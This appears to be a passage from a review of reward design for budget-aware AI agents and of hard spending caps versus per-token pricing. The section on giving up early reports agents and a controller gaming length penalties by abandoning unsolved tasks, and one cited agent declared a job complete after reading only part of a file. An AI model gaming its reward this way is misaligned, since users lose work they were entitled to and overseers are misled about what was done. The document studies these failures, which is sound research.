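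These rankings are uncertain because most come from a single training run per setting. Lamb and colleagues retrained the larger model on step budgets with two more random seeds for two of the rewards. At middling budgets, the three Linear-Mag runs differed by around ten points and the three Sigmoid-Gate runs by a few. Averaging over eight settings reduces some of this noise, but the 0.4-point gap between Dual and Gate is still far too small to matter, and the gap of about four points between Gate and Trunc might also disappear with other seeds. Linear-Mag's weakness is better established, because it generally did worse than Sigmoid-Gate at tight and middling budgets whichever seed they used, although the two came closer at the most generous budgets.

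The experiment is narrow in other ways too. Both models are small and from the same family, every environment is simulated, and each agent manages only one resource at a time. The prompts also included advice on saving each resource, and Lamb and colleagues didn't test the rewards without that advice.

### What "hard" and "soft" run together

Calling a reward hard or soft mixes up three properties: whether the run can continue past the budget, whether the reward drops suddenly there, and whether spending below the limit reduces it. Gate is hard in that an over-budget success earns no reward, but it never stops a run. Linear-Cost has no sudden drop, but unlike Gate, it reduces the reward for spending from the first step.

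Gradual penalties did no better as a group than sudden ones. Among the rewards that let the run continue, shortfalls ranged from 2.92 to 7.46 points with a sudden drop and from 3.75 to 14.01 without one. The size of the penalty seems to matter more than its shape. An agent that succeeds after going 10% over budget still scores 0.95 under Linear-Mag, 0.90 under Sigmoid-Gate and 0.82 under Exp-Mag, although all three are failures when measured by within-budget success. Linear-Mag therefore gives the agent little reason to shorten a run that is slightly over budget, and its results were by far the worst.

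Dual adds a learned penalty for crossing the limit to Linear-Mag, so the reward drops suddenly at that point. This reduced the shortfall from 14.01 points to 2.92. The Rate reward, which uses only the learned penalty, left a shortfall of 7.46 points. When every attempt in a group goes over budget, that penalty is the same for all of them and has no effect on what the model learns. The part of Dual that grows with the overrun still separates the attempts, which matters most early in training, when an agent with a tight budget may never finish in time.

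Penalizing steps within the budget made no consistent difference. Sigmoid, which penalizes them, did slightly worse than Sigmoid-Gate, which doesn't. Linear-Cost did much better than Linear-Mag, although both add the same penalty for each step over budget until the run reaches twice its budget. One possible reason is that Linear-Cost still rewards the agent for finishing sooner when it is already under budget, so the agent builds up a margin.

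### Why an unpaid run is worth finishing

Gate and Trunc offer the cleanest comparison in the study because neither rewards success beyond the budget. They differ in which steps the model trains on. If an agent with a budget of 20 steps would have taken 30, Trunc ends the run at step 20, so training never includes the last ten. Gate lets the agent continue after the harness reports that the budget is gone. If another attempt in the group succeeded within budget, the long run scores below average, and training makes everything in it less likely, including the choice to keep working past the limit.

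That could easily improve compliance. It is less clear why it would also help the agent solve more tasks in time. Perhaps agents behave similarly just before and just after the limit, for example by exploring further when they should be finishing, so discouraging that behavior after the limit also discourages it before. Under Trunc, every training run stays within budget automatically, so we can't tell from compliance during training whether the agent has learned to stop by itself.

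Lamb and colleagues also suggest that when successes within budget are rare, the model can learn how to solve a task from runs that go over budget. If all four attempts go over budget and one of them succeeds, Gate gives every attempt a zero, and the model learns nothing from them. Sigmoid-Gate scores the successful attempt above the failures, so the model can learn to solve the task first and shorten its solution later.

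Continuing takes more computing, because the training program has to generate the extra steps. Lamb and colleagues compared the rewards after the same number of updates, not the same amount of computing. When they trained with two other rewards for 200 updates instead of 120, success improved at many budgets. Using the computing that Trunc saves to train with it for longer might therefore close part of the gap.

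### Overlong answers in math training

Designers faced the same choice earlier with single answers. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open system for training models to reason about math problems, where each answer has a maximum length. By default, trainers gave truncated answers a bad score. *DAPO* argues that this adds noise, because sound reasoning can earn a bad score just for being long. One alternative, overlong filtering, leaves truncated answers out of the update. This avoids penalizing good work for reaching the limit, but it discards the run. Pardo and colleagues would instead estimate how the run might have ended.

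The other alternative, Soft Overlong Punishment, adds a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the maximum. If n is the length of the answer, L the maximum and W the width of the zone where the penalty applies, the amount added to the score is:

| Length of answer | Amount added |
| --- | --- |
| n ≤ L − W | 0 |
| L − W < n ≤ L | (L − W − n) / W |
| n > L | −1 |

*ReSPO* (2026) still uses a penalty of this kind, with a maximum of 8,192 tokens and a penalty that applies over the second half of that length. A right answer normally scores 1 and a wrong one −1. A right answer of 6,144 tokens scores 0.5, and one of 8,192 tokens scores 0, which is better than a wrong answer of any length.

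Linear-Mag adapts this rule but places the penalty differently. In *ReSPO*, the penalty begins at half the limit and peaks at the limit. Lamb and colleagues set L to twice the budget and W to the budget itself, so their penalty begins only once the agent has gone over budget. Linear-Mag's poor results therefore don't show that the original rule is weak, because the original pushes the model to finish before the limit.

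The evidence for the original is mixed. *VL Norm* (2025) tested both of *DAPO*'s alternatives on a 3-billion-parameter model learning an arithmetic game, and neither helped. Overlong filtering produced the longest answers, probably because it did not penalize overlong ones. The soft punishment produced the shortest answers, which limited how much the model explored and how well it performed.

*StartLux-Decision* (2026) trained models to reason before making decisions, with a hard limit of 4,096 tokens and a penalty that started at different points. On a set of paired, calculation-heavy decisions, the model got 52.9% right when the penalty started at 512 tokens, 59.2% when it started at 2,048, and 61.7% with no penalty. But without a penalty, about a third of the reasoning hit the limit, compared with about a tenth when the penalty started at 3,072 tokens. An early penalty can therefore stop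 a model from doing calculation it needs, while a late one mostly keeps it from reaching the limit.

*DLER* (2025) defends plain truncation. It suggests that much of the accuracy lost under a simple length cut-off comes from the way trainers update the model, and it changes three parts of the training:

- **Scaling the scores.** The program adjusts scores by their spread across the whole batch of problems, where the usual method uses the spread within each group of attempts.
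- **Larger updates.** Training normally restricts how far one update can change the probability of a token. *DLER* raises the upper limit, so choices that used to be rare can become common faster.
- **Choosing the problems.** The program removes problems whose attempts don't give a balanced signal, such as those where every attempt fails.

With all of these changes, a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 answered competition math problems in fewer tokens after 450 training steps. It also recovered all the accuracy it had lost when the trainers changed only the scaling.

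This is compatible with Trunc's weak results. Lamb and colleagues took Trunc from *DLER* but trained it with the same method as their other rewards, whereas *DLER* changed the method to suit the rule. They did drop groups of attempts that gave no training signal, which is close to how *DLER* chooses problems, but they didn't scale the scores across the batch or raise the upper limit on updates. Nobody has yet tested *DLER*'s full method against Gate or Dual on agents.

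Agent tasks also differ from math problems. A cut-off can stop an agent from submitting work it has already done, so a truncated run is a less reliable indication of what the model was about to achieve than a truncated math answer is.

### When giving up early pays

Penalties, unlike a plain cut-off, can encourage an agent to give up early, because they can give unequal scores to attempts that all failed. Under Linear-Cost, an agent with 20 steps that gives up after 4 scores −0.10, while one that works for 18 steps before failing scores −0.45. If every attempt at a hard task fails, training will reinforce the one that gave up first. Gate and Trunc score every failure as zero, so the agent learns nothing from such a group.

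*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) reports an extreme case from training a small model on grade-school math. The reward added another term to the score for correctness. Training programs often skip groups of attempts that all score the same, since the model can't learn from them. With the extra term, groups in which every attempt failed still had differing scores, so the program hardly ever skipped them. In 40 steps, the average answer shrank from 266 tokens to 14, and accuracy fell from 71.6% to 16.0%. A second run used the same reward but skipped groups based on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy rose from 71.4% to 76.3%, and answers grew slightly longer.

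Such a collapse isn't inevitable. Lamb and colleagues also kept groups of failures when their scores differed, and Linear-Cost still had the third-smallest shortfall.

Designers have found several ways to keep a penalty from rewarding agents for giving up. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) trains search agents with a bonus equal to the share of the budget they leave unused, but gives it only for correct answers. Before other adjustments, an agent that answers correctly after using 40% of its budget gets a bonus of 0.6, while one that gives up at the same point gets no bonus. L1's reward for staying under a maximum length works similarly.

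*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (2026) penalizes giving up early. It trains a controller that decides when a reasoning model should stop. With a penalty only for going over budget, the controller could avoid the penalty by stopping on unsolved questions. The revised reward subtracts up to a fixed amount for a wrong answer, with a larger deduction the further spending is over or under budget. Penalizing unused budget assumes that more work would have helped. On a task the model can't solve, the same rule rewards using the whole budget before failing.

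*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) sets each problem's budget at the median length of the model's own earlier correct answers. It then subtracts a penalty small enough that a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, whatever their lengths. Its developers prefer this to withholding the whole reward at the limit because the score changes smoothly and always reflects whether the answer is right. Gate lacks both of these sensible properties but still came second in Lamb and colleagues' comparison.

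The right choice may also depend on the kind of work. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, was trained with a penalty on tool calls that applied only to correct runs for search and general tool use, but to every run for knowledge work.

### Budget training in large models

Kimi K3 is the largest model here with a published account of budget training. It is an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about 300 times as many as the larger of Lamb and colleagues' models. Its developers' report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort on general, agentic and coding tasks. According to Lamb and colleagues, the developers trained a separate expert model for each level, using a reward with a sudden drop, and then combined the experts into one. Lamb and colleagues credit Kimi K3 as the source of Gate-Neg and trace Linear-Cost to another large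 model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so leading developers haven't settled on one kind of penalty either.

Combining the experts takes separate training. *ORBIT* (2026), which similarly combines experts for different reasoning budgets, explains that reinforcement learning alone is slow because a run of thousands of tokens earns a single score. In *ORBIT*, the combined model writes its own answers and the expert for the chosen budget corrects it at every token, so the model gets far more guidance from each answer.

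Gate-Neg suits a product like this better than its rank among the ten rewards suggests. A user who picks a low effort level usually wants a short run, and nothing cuts the model off if it takes too long, so natural compliance matters more than it would under a hard cap. But an effort level is much less precise than a budget. Kimi's documentation lists three settings, "low", "high" and "max", with "max" as the default. A developer with a budget of 20 steps or 50,000 tokens can't express that with an effort setting. Lamb and colleagues' small agents accept any number, including ones they never saw in training, but they still exceed it often enough that a strict budget also needs a cut-off.

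## In use, do hard stops or soft costs fail more gracefully?

During training, a run can be allowed to continue past its budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, most of the methods that allowed this taught small agents to budget better than cutting runs off did. The choice has to be considered separately for agents in use, because somebody pays for the extra tokens and a cut-off can destroy work that somebody wanted.

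### Ten contracts and a report

Take an invented job. An agent has to check ten supplier contracts, at 10,000 tokens each, and then write a 5,000-token report. Nobody can use the checks without the report. The whole job takes 105,000 tokens, and the owner's limit is 80,000. Three equally skilled agents attempt it:

| Agent | Contracts checked | Report | Tokens used | Contracts the owner can use |
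| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't know the limit, stopped at the cap | 8 | No | 80,000 | 0 |
| Sees a countdown and reserves the report | 7 | Yes | 75,000 | 7 |
| Pays a price per token, with no cap | 10 | Yes | 105,000 | 10 |

The agent without a countdown falls 5,000 tokens short of what it needs to write a report on eight contracts. The agent with a countdown has 10,000 tokens left after seven contracts. An eighth would use up the tokens needed for the report, so it writes the report and leaves 5,000 tokens unspent.

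The third agent's behavior depends on the price of tokens. Suppose each contract in the report is worth $1 to the owner and a thousand tokens cost 5 cents. Checking another contract then adds $1 of value and costs 50 cents, so the agent checks all ten and goes 31% over the limit. The owner ends up $4.75 ahead, compared with $3.25 for the seven-contract report. This is the best result of the three if the limit was only a preference, but a failure if the owner could not pay for more than 80,000 tokens.

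No price would make this agent stop near 80,000 tokens, because all ten contracts are worth checking below about 9.5 cents per thousand tokens and none is worth checking above that price. A price can control total spending only if later subtasks are worth less than earlier ones and the owner knows by how much.

The estimates can also be wrong. If each contract takes 12,000 tokens, the agent with the countdown stops after six contracts and uses 77,000 tokens, while the agent with a per-token price uses 125,000. If one file is corrupt and the agent keeps trying to open it, a price stops the attempts only once the agent expects them to fail, which could take a long time because agents usually underestimate how much work remains. A cap limits the loss to 80,000 tokens.

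A small change to the harness would let the uninformed agent report its findings. In *PowerBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about electricity grids, the harness disables all tools when the agent reaches its limit on time or tool calls, then gives it one turn to answer from the evidence it has collected. Under that rule, the uninformed agent would use 85,000 tokens, 6% over the limit, and report on eight contracts, one more than the agent with the countdown.

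### Do agents respond to a price?

Unlike the third agent in the example, real agents often don't weigh each step against its cost. *AllocBench* (2026) tested one small model, Claude Haiku, and raised the charge for what it built. In one setting, the model became more selective as the charge rose but still overspent at some of the higher charges. In another, where it wrote code, it spent its full budget at every charge, even when the best plan was to build almost nothing.

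*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) similarly reports that agents fail to explore optimally when exploring has an explicit cost, whether they are prompted or trained with reinforcement learning. They made better trade-offs when they were also given information about how uncertain their situation was. That makes sense, because an agent that knows what a search costs still has to judge how likely the search is to help. Ramp Labs warned an agent that its grade would fall as it spent more, but the warning included nothing to help with that judgment and had no effect.

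*Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026) compared a price with a hard limit in a simulation that involved no language model. A simple program received a stream of possible actions with random costs. Under the price, the program took any action worth more than λ times its cost. λ was set so that average spending matched the budget, but the program still exceeded it in 91.5% of runs. Under the hard limit, each action's predicted cost was checked against the money left. The program then never exceeded the budget and used 99.9% of it.

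The price was at a disadvantage because its rule ignored how much money remained. A price that rose as the remaining budget shrank should do better. The 91.5% overrun rate is also surprisingly high. If average spending equaled the budget, one would expect roughly half the runs to go over, so the rate may partly reflect how the simulation set λ. Even so, a price that produces the right average spending can lead to many individual overruns.

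### What a cut-off cost in practice

In *Agent in a Bottle* (October 2026), capable agents ran into a hard cap even though they knew about it. Each agent had to process millions of items, too many for its model to read one by one, but it could write a program or train a small model to do the work cheaply. The three jobs were extracting details from product listings, judging whether products matched shoppers' searches, and detecting AI-written text.

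The budget was 5 million tokens, with output tokens counting double and cached input tokens counting as a tenth. The prompt included a warning that the harness would stop the run when the budget ran out, and the agent could check the balance at any time. Ten models attempted each job twice, making 60 runs.

The harness stopped 21 runs at the token limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required file. Four of the eight were GPT-5.6 Sol runs. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the budget soon ran out. Letting an agent look up its remaining balance doesn't help while a script is using up the tokens.

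The researchers then repeated all 21 stopped runs with the budget still stated but the cut-off disabled. Each job has its own measure, on which 1 is a perfect score. These are the averages they report for two models, with the new runs replacing the stopped ones:

| Model and job | With the cut-off | Stopped runs repeated without it | Share of the model's score when it reads items one by one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
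| Claude Opus 5, AI detection | 0.713 | 0.929 | Over 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AI detection | 0.500 | 0.800 | About 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, product details | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, search matches | 0.198 | 0.272 | About 49% |

Opus's average obscures a large difference between its two original detection runs. One scored 0.925, so the other must have scored about 0.50, which is what an agent gets for delivering nothing. The cap seems to have made that run worthless.

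Other failures were unrelated to the cap. The remaining 39 runs ended when the agent declared the job complete. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once read the first 49 lines of a file, ignored a notice that there were more, answered only those 49 and finished with almost 4.95 million tokens unused. Claude Sonnet 5 twice ran a small model over the product listings without training it, and scored 0.194 and 0.113, compared with 0.444 when it read the items itself. Without the cut-off, 47 of the 60 runs still scored clearly below what the same model achieved item by item, compared with 48 with it.

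The repeats started from scratch, so they don't show what the stopped runs would have produced if they had continued. Runs chosen because they went badly also tend to go better the second time, with or without a cap. Resuming the stopped runs would have been a cleaner test. The paper also doesn't report how much overspending the better scores required.

### The missing comparison

A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that ran the same finished agent on the same tasks both under a hard cap and under a price per token. *Agent in a Bottle* removed the cap but charged nothing for the overrun. The bug-fixing experiment by Nabi and colleagues comes closest, because it randomized whether a stated budget of 1,532 tokens was enforced, but it didn't charge for tokens either.

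| Stated budget of 1,532 tokens | Programs repaired | Tokens per run | Tokens per repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| Enforced | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Without enforcement, the agent used about six times the stated budget on average, but this average is misleading because 121 of the 544 runs continued until they hit a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens. If those runs used close to the full amount, they account for more than nine tenths of all the tokens. The unenforced budget therefore failed mainly by letting hopeless runs continue, while the enforced budget failed mainly by stopping some runs that would have succeeded. A cap several times higher might have avoided much of both losses.

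A frontier agent might respect an unenforced budget better. A proper comparison would run the same agent under a cap, under a price, and under both, with average spending held equal, and measure the value of what it delivered.

### Alerts, overshoot and pauses

Setting a spending limit doesn't always stop requests once the limit is reached. In May 2024, OpenAI introduced a monthly limit for projects and promised to reject requests beyond it. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) welcomed this as protection against "accidental bankruptcy" if a public demo became popular. According to a post in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, the company's settings later described the monthly budget as a soft threshold that triggered alerts while requests continued. In another thread, *Project limits not being respected*, a customer who tested a $1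 limit reports that a warning email arrived but the calls kept working.

OpenAI's *Spend limits* now distinguishes alerts from hard limits. An alert sends a notification and lets traffic continue, while a hard limit, which the customer has to switch on, makes further requests fail. An agent running overnight with only an alert set can keep spending until someone reads the notification and acts on it.

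Spending can overshoot hard limits too. In *Budgets*, a worked example from Anthropic, Avilla (2026) sets a 10-cent cap on an agent researching software companies. The system checks spending only between requests, so the session stopped at 12 cents. The 2-cent overrun was 20% of this cap but would be 0.4% of a $5 cap.

The overshoot grows when several agents share a budget, because each may check the balance and start a call before the others have recorded theirs. If 10 cents remain and 20 sub-agents each start a 10-cent call, the group could overspend by $1.90. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) links 11 cases in a catalog of public bug reports to this kind of race. In Khan's test, a shared counter with no protection against the race overshot in all 30 trials, while one that let only one agent update the balance at a time never did.

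A harness can avoid most overshoot by reserving the estimated cost before each call and refunding what the agent doesn't use. But Khan's default estimates reserve four to six times the real cost, so near the limit the harness may refuse calls that would have fit within the budget. The method is also unreliable for reasoning models, because providers can charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover.

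What happens after a hard stop matters more than overshooting the cap by a few cents. Avilla's agent had made 11 tool calls and written nothing when it reached the cap. The session paused with its files, tool state and conversation intact. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed the interrupted turn and finished its brief for a total of $1.83.

In the contract example, a pause makes the worst ending recoverable. The uninformed agent needs 25,000 more tokens to finish everything, or 5,000 if told to write the report immediately. After a termination that kept nothing, the owner would need another 105,000 tokens. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes the general point that ending an agent can discard what it has learned and its unfinished plans, which checkpoint files may not contain.

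Whether an agent can pause and resume depends on its harness, though. Raising a hard limit at OpenAI restores access to the model, but the agent can continue only if its harness kept the conversation. Docker treats a budget stop as final. It also keeps the spending count in memory, so restarting the server resets the budget even if the old conversation resumes. A pause also doesn't undo anything, so if the agent was halfway through replacing a live system, the system stays half-replaced until someone responds.

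### Should hard caps be the default?

In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, Willison (2026) argues that services which charge by usage should cut customers off at a set amount by default, with a prominent checkbox for anyone who prefers to remove the cap and accept the bill. Agents make it easy to start programs that call paid services or rent computers, even for people who have never managed such costs. An email sent at midnight doesn't help someone who is asleep while the charges accumulate.

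Khan's catalog documents 63 confirmed overruns between 2023 and 2026 across 21 agent-building projects. Khan notes that a single retry loop can run up thousands of dollars before anyone notices. Because Khan looked for overruns in public reports, the catalog can't show how common they are.

The main objection to hard caps is that they can shut down something useful. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt production traffic. Willison replies that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000. That is probably true for a personal project, but an online shop that takes $50,000 a day could lose more from a day of errors than from the bill.

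Willison's proposal lets the shop opt out of the cap, so the dispute is about who should bear the consequences of forgetting to choose. A large business is more likely to have someone who checks the settings and more able to absorb the cost of a mistake. A hobbyist who doesn't know that charges can keep climbing won't switch on a cap. This difference favors a hard cap by default, as long as the service makes it obvious and easy to raise.

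The case for a cap is even stronger when it applies to a single agent run, because an account-wide cap can take down every application a company runs, while a run-level cap interrupts one task and may just pause it. But Docker's runs have no budget unless the developer sets one. Anthropic's hosted sessions also have no cap by default, and a developer can't add one after the session starts.

Cloud companies are moving toward Willison's position, though they don't yet set caps by default. Google Cloud introduced optional monthly caps in July 2026. In September, Amazon's AWS announced a limit that pauses a project for the rest of the month, initially for only some customers.

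### An advisory budget under a hard ceiling

Anthropic recommends combining an advisory budget that Claude can pace itself against with an enforced maximum to stop runaway generation. The maximum should be higher than the budget, because Claude may exceed the budget when stopping in the middle of an action would be more disruptive than finishing it. If the two were equal, the maximum would interrupt those actions.

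Suppose the owner of the contract job states a budget of 80,000 tokens and enforces a ceiling of 95,000. An agent that misjudges and starts an eighth contract can still finish it and write the report, using 85,000 tokens in total. An agent that ignores the budget hits the ceiling halfway through the tenth contract, before it has written a report. The owner has then paid for 15,000 more tokens than under the plain cap and still has nothing usable. Combining a stated budget with a higher ceiling helps agents that respond to the budget. For the others, the harness also needs to pause the run or force a final report.

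Anthropic doesn't offer advisory task budgets and an enforced session-wide cap together. The enforced setting it recommends, `max_tokens`, caps only a single response, so a run of 50 requests with a maximum of 128,000 tokens each could generate 6.4 million tokens. Only its Managed Agents service enforces a cap on a whole session, as in Avilla's example, and that service doesn't support task budgets. A developer who wants both has to add up usage across requests and enforce the cap in their own harness.

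The ceiling needs room for normal variation, the last step and the report. Bai and colleagues suggest that a provider could use even a rough forecast to decide when to ask for the user's approval before an expensive run.

Anthropic hasn't published success rates for the combination. The best evidence comes from *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 160 bookkeeping tasks. Its harness shows the agent its remaining tokens at every step, enforces a cap, and allows one extra turn to submit an answer when the tokens run out. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored slightly higher with a cap of 5 million tokens than with unlimited tokens. Benchek and colleagues suggest that a visible limit makes an agent commit to an answer, while an agent without a limit keeps exploring after it has found its best answer. They give no figures for the difference,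 and they didn't test the countdown, cap and extra turn separately.

The same harness did badly when the cap was too low. With $1 per task, Fable 5 met 11.8% of the grading criteria and scored zero on 38.8% of tasks. With $50, it met 55.2%. Muse Spark 1.1, whose runs cost far less, rose only from 47.2% to about 52%. A countdown and a final turn can't make up for a budget too small for the work, and a dollar cap that is ample for one model can be far too low for another.
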